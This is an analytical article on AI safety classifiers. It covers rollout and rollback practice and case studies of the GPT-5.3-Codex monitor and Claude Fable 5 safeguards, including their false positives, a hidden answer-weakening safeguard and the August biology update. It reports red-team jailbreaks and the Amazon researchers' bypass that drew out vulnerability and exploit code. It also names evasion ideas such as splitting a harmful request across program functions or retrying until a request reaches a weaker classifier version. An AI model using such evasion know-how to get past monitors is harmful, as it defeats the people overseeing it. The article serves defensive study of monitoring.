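In a staged rollout, the operator applies the new version's decisions to a small share of traffic and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would average five flags a day from 1% of its traffic. If a fault made the rate ten times as high, the operator would see about 50 flags and notice the problem on the first day. If the rate merely doubled, there would be about ten, which could be chance. With 10% of traffic, the same doubling would raise the count from 50 to 100 in one day, and the operator would easily notice the increase.

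While two versions of the classifier are running, the operator should assign each account to one of them. If the system chose a version at random for each request, an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the version that missed it. An attacker with several accounts may still find the weaker version, so the operator should keep this period short.

Each stage adds to the release time. If a cautious rollout takes five days instead of two, the average exposure in the earlier example rises from 15.5 to 18.5 days. For an urgent fix, the operator can run both versions on all traffic and refuse a request if either flags it. In the shadow example, this would refuse 650 requests in a million instead of 500. It still stops everything the old version would have stopped, and the operator can retire the old version after the remaining checks.

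Before the rollout, the team should decide which results will trigger a rollback to the old version. A jump in flags or complaints is easy to measure within hours, but a rise in missed harmful requests is harder to detect, so the team should keep sending known attacks through the live system and label a sample of the requests each version passes. Every logged verdict should include the version that produced it so that reviewers can compare the two versions.

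A rollback works only if the team has saved everything the old version needs, including its thresholds, policy text, rules and the code that prepares its input. If the assistant changed at the same time, an old probe may not work with the new assistant's activations. It is therefore safer to keep each probe paired with the assistant it was trained on and, where possible, to release a new assistant and a new external classifier on different days.

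Rolling back an update also restores the vulnerability it had fixed, so the temporary rule against that attack should stay in place until the team has confirmed that the new version works. If the faulty version had been labelling data for later training, the team also has to remove those labels, or the next version will learn the same faults.

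## The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex after launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. Both models had guard classifiers that covered whole fields of legitimate work, and both companies soon had to change how those classifiers operated. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves, and neither published a miss rate for live traffic. Users and outside testers provided evidence about false positives but much less about misses.

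### The monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

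OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier identifies text about cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, then checks for harmful actions, such as stealing data, and for high-risk "dual-use" tasks, which are useful to both defenders and attackers, such as large-scale scanning.

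OpenAI tested the second stage, a reasoning model, on difficult examples labelled by cybersecurity experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. On user prompts, the model caught 77.8% of the items it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. On the assistant's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. Because OpenAI chose difficult examples, these results don't predict performance on live traffic.

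Testers got past OpenAI's monitor before launch. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test prompts. Another spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps in the monitor's coverage and found 132 misses. Experts labelled these under an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, so some might not count as misses under the updated one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took about ten hours to write a single-message jailbreak that, with up to 200 attempts, succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI launched anyway, partly because it expected its account checks to catch people who evaded the monitor.

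### Mistaken flags on ordinary development work

After launch, OpenAI sent some flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI says it expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and that work unrelated to cybersecurity might occasionally trigger it. The document doesn't give the number of affected users.

On 12 February, a user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026) showing that GPT-5.2 had answered even though the user had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. The user had received no notice and checked the log only because the model had become slower. The problem later returned even though the user had verified their identity. OpenAI was still adding notices at the time, according to a company statement that a participant quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's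 forum.

The log does not show why GPT-5.2 answered. The user would have seen the same thing whether the classifier misjudged that request, the account had an earlier flag, or the software had a fault. OpenAI could investigate by replaying the request through the classifier and checking the account's earlier flags, but an outsider could not.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists further complaints that users filed between February and April, including one from someone reorganising a user interface and another from someone preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. Complaints are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, but OpenAI could add the harmless work they describe to its test set.

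The complaints began within a week of launch, so pre-launch mismatch and OpenAI's decision to accept more false positives are more likely causes than drift. Some of the April reports could reflect drift as developers brought new kinds of work to the model. Checking that would require false-positive rates from both months, which OpenAI has not published.

### Flagging an account or a request

OpenAI also tracked flags by account and could restrict a user's access after repeated flags. The company argues that cyber risk is best judged over a whole operation, since an attacker can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. This is a good reason to keep a history of flags, but doing so puts frequent users at a disadvantage.

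Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, errors are independent, and the system reroutes an account after three flags in a month. A developer who sends 400 harmless requests a month has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags, while one who sends 4,000 has a 32% chance. An operator should therefore adjust the limit for each account's traffic and check how many of its flags came from the same file or project.

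OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. This change in enforcement policy can reduce the harm from a wrong flag without making the classifier more accurate, because the flag affects one answer instead of a month's work. However, request-level checks can't use the account's history to recognise an attack split into small steps.

For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the safety messages users see depend on recent account activity as well as the request, and some users can retry with a faster but less capable model. In the API rules for its later cyber-capable models, OpenAI says it may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access if the organisation has not supplied an identifier for each user. With identifiers, it may be able to restrict only the user responsible.

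Outsiders can no longer test how the change would have affected GPT-5.3-Codex on ChatGPT plans. By June, neither that model nor its fallback was available in Codex on those plans, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked the company to bring back the newer of the two.

### "What is protein?"

Fable 5 launched on 9 June with much broader classifiers. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, along with requests its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted.

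Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was rerouted to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. In Exploring ChatGPT's *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, another user describes being rerouted after asking for a summary of a public article.

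Drift is an unlikely explanation for the protein question, since Fable 5 had been public for only a day. Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the classifier may have been applying its rules correctly when it flagged the question. The flag was still a false positive because the question was harmless, but more training data labelled under the same rules would not have fixed it. Anthropic may have updated the classifier before the second attempt, although one question asked twice is too little evidence to be sure.

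### One average for very different users

Anthropic said that safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions, based on what it called "early data". It published the figure on launch day, so the data must have come mainly from use before the general release. Early users may have had different interests from the public, so the figure could have been unreliable from the start.

Outside evaluators measured much higher rates on some tests. The table combines Anthropic's figure with those reported in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

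| Traffic or test | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | less than 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates can all be correct because the tests cover different subjects. If 4% of sessions concern biology, and all of those trigger a fallback but no others do, the overall rate is 4%, yet a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. Biologists could therefore learn almost nothing about what to expect from Anthropic's average, and a breakdown by subject would have been far more useful to them.

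Vals AI, a company that tests models, also ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions it refused and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, which implies that it refused at least 37% of the questions. Most people do not ask graduate-level science questions, so this result does not give a typical user's fallback rate, but it shows that the overall average poorly described the people who do ask them.

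### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with another safeguard that, when it detected work on developing frontier language models, would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling because he could lose access to the model's full abilities without knowing it.

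On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible by openly sending the flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in its 11 June changelog that a previous version had described the initial safeguard. The policy change affected how flagged requests were handled and did not require a more accurate classifier.

Hiding a safeguard can hinder attackers, who have less reason to try new wording after receiving an answer. Facebook gained time in the same way when it let phishers believe their messages had been sent. But with Fable 5's safeguard hidden, researchers whose harmless requests were flagged by mistake would not know to complain, and Anthropic would lose a source of labels for correcting the classifier. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 300 answers a day on a service with a million daily requests. Researchers comparing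 models could also publish wrong results without realising it. The visible fallback avoids these problems, but it also lets attackers see that their wording failed.

### The bypass and the suspension

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

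The bypass is the clearest example in either case of an attacker adapting to a classifier, although the attackers were researchers. They found a way to ask for the same task that changed the classifier's decision. Anthropic does not credit any drift alarm with finding the bypass, and requests this rare would probably not trigger one.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could reproduce the demonstration. This is a good reason not to treat the report as evidence that attackers had gained Fable 5's strongest abilities. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and a technique that unlocks one low-risk task might still help someone unlock a more dangerous one.

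The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many cases it tested. If testers made 300 independent attempts and all failed, the 95% upper limit on the technique's success rate would be about 1%. Even that result would not estimate the miss rate on other attacks. The retrained guards in Peng and colleagues' experiment had likewise faced only variants of known strategies.

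The fix also increased false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benefit justified it. The benefit may have been small in this case, because the system now sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help. The stronger reason for the fix is to prevent people from extending the technique to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

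An operator would also have trouble comparing the classifier's flag rates before and after the suspension, because the users may have changed as well as the classifier. Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscription plans through 7 July, up to a limit, and then charged usage credits for it. Casual users may have been less willing to pay than professional programmers, and losing those casual users would cause covariate shift. Comparing the same kinds of request in both periods or running the old classifier in a shadow deployment would reduce this problem.

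### The safety margin

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. The idea is that a weak jailbreak may get one of these requests past the classifier, but not a dangerous one.

Suppose a dangerous request normally scores 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. The request passes if the classifier's threshold is 0.7, but the classifier still flags it if the threshold is 0.5. The lower threshold also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

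The argument for a margin works for jailbreaks that lower the score a little, but it is weaker for those that make a dangerous request look completely ordinary, for example by scattering it across the functions of a program. An operator can measure the margin's value by running recent attacks at both thresholds and counting those that only the lower threshold catches. Anthropic's posts explain the margin with diagrams but do not report such a count.

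Anthropic is also drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The scores could help an operator decide whether a new attack needs an immediate rule or can wait for the next scheduled retraining, but they would not make that decision automatic. Anthropic said the Amazon bypass added little capability, but the government judged the risk differently, which led to a suspension of more than two weeks.

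### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products in Anthropic's own testing. Users should see fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. The system still blocked requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, but now sent them to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

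Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The update changed the policy and was also meant to make the classifier better at applying it. The correct verdict on a question such as "What is protein?" changed from block to allow. This is concept shift, which can happen without any change in users' questions.

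The 85% is a reduction in fallbacks, not in the error rate. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them dangerous. After an 85% reduction, the new one flags 150. If those include all 20 dangerous requests, the update has removed only false positives. If they include only ten, it has also let through half of the dangerous requests the old classifier caught. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no miss rate. An operator making such a change should have experts label a sample of the requests that only the old classifier would have flagged.

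Other Anthropic models also had narrower safeguards than Fable 5 at launch. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 when a cybersecurity request is flagged. The lower rate may reflect different rules and a less dangerous model, so it is not evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

### Fallback instead of refusal

A false positive does less harm when there is a fallback, because the user still gets an answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of the tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to the loss in quality. Opus 4.8 alone scored 15.8% on the test.

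For developers using the API, a flag produced a refusal by default, and they had to enable the fallback themselves. A false positive could therefore cause a slightly worse answer in Anthropic's own app but a complete failure in a customer's product. Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log event instead of in the answer. Someone who measured answer quality without reading those events could mistake a change in the fallback rate for a change in Fable 5 itself.

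The choice of fallback model also affects safety. A weaker model is a suitable fallback only if it cannot give dangerous help with the flagged subject or has safeguards of its own. When a company moves to a newer fallback, as Anthropic did in August, it needs to repeat its tests on the flagged requests, because a harmless model's replacement may be much more capable, even if it comes only months later.

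### Trusted access

Both companies offered some professionals a way around the broad restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies can request access for whole teams. The programme covers work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Members must still follow OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker might pass the identity check, so the programme reduces but does not eliminate uncertainty about users' intentions.

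Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It also planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. Separating the subjects makes sense because a vaccine researcher has no obvious need for help with hacking. In August, Anthropic said it was still committed to developing trusted access for biology researchers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards.

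These programmes also change the traffic that the general classifier receives. Suppose it flags 1,000 cybersecurity requests a day, 950 from legitimate professionals and 50 from attackers, so its precision is 5%. If the professionals who send 80% of those legitimate requests move to trusted access, 190 legitimate requests and 50 attacks remain, and precision rises to 21% even though the classifier has not improved. Operators therefore need to compare error rates within each group before and after a programme begins, and to keep sampling traffic from trusted accounts, which an attacker could steal or misuse.

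### For and against cautious thresholds

Anthropic's main argument for caution is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. With the earlier release, programmers could use the model during that time, and biology students could still get answers from Opus 4.8. Thousands of weaker answers could be justified if a request the classifier missed might help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies also expected to narrow their restrictions as they learned from live traffic.

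Users who lost access had good reasons to object, since they were often paying for a model they could not use for their work, and neither company could say exactly when that would change. Security professionals were especially likely to send requests that resembled attacks, so safeguards against hacking could also slow their defensive work. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" while praising the model.

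False positives can also reduce safety. OpenAI warns that they increase the number of cases its systems and staff must review, which can delay the detection of real attackers. If a team can review 200 flagged accounts a day and 5% of them belong to attackers, it finds about 10 attackers a day. If 20% did, it would find about 40. A lower threshold might flag more attackers but leave most of them waiting for review.

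The argument for caution is strongest when a classifier triggers a visible fallback for a single request, on a subject where one miss could do great harm. It is weaker when the classifier restricts a whole account, because a few mistakes can then interrupt weeks of harmless work, and when it covers common coding tasks that other available models can already do. Setting the threshold well requires miss rates and false-positive rates for each subject at several possible settings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published these rates for live traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company set its threshold too low.
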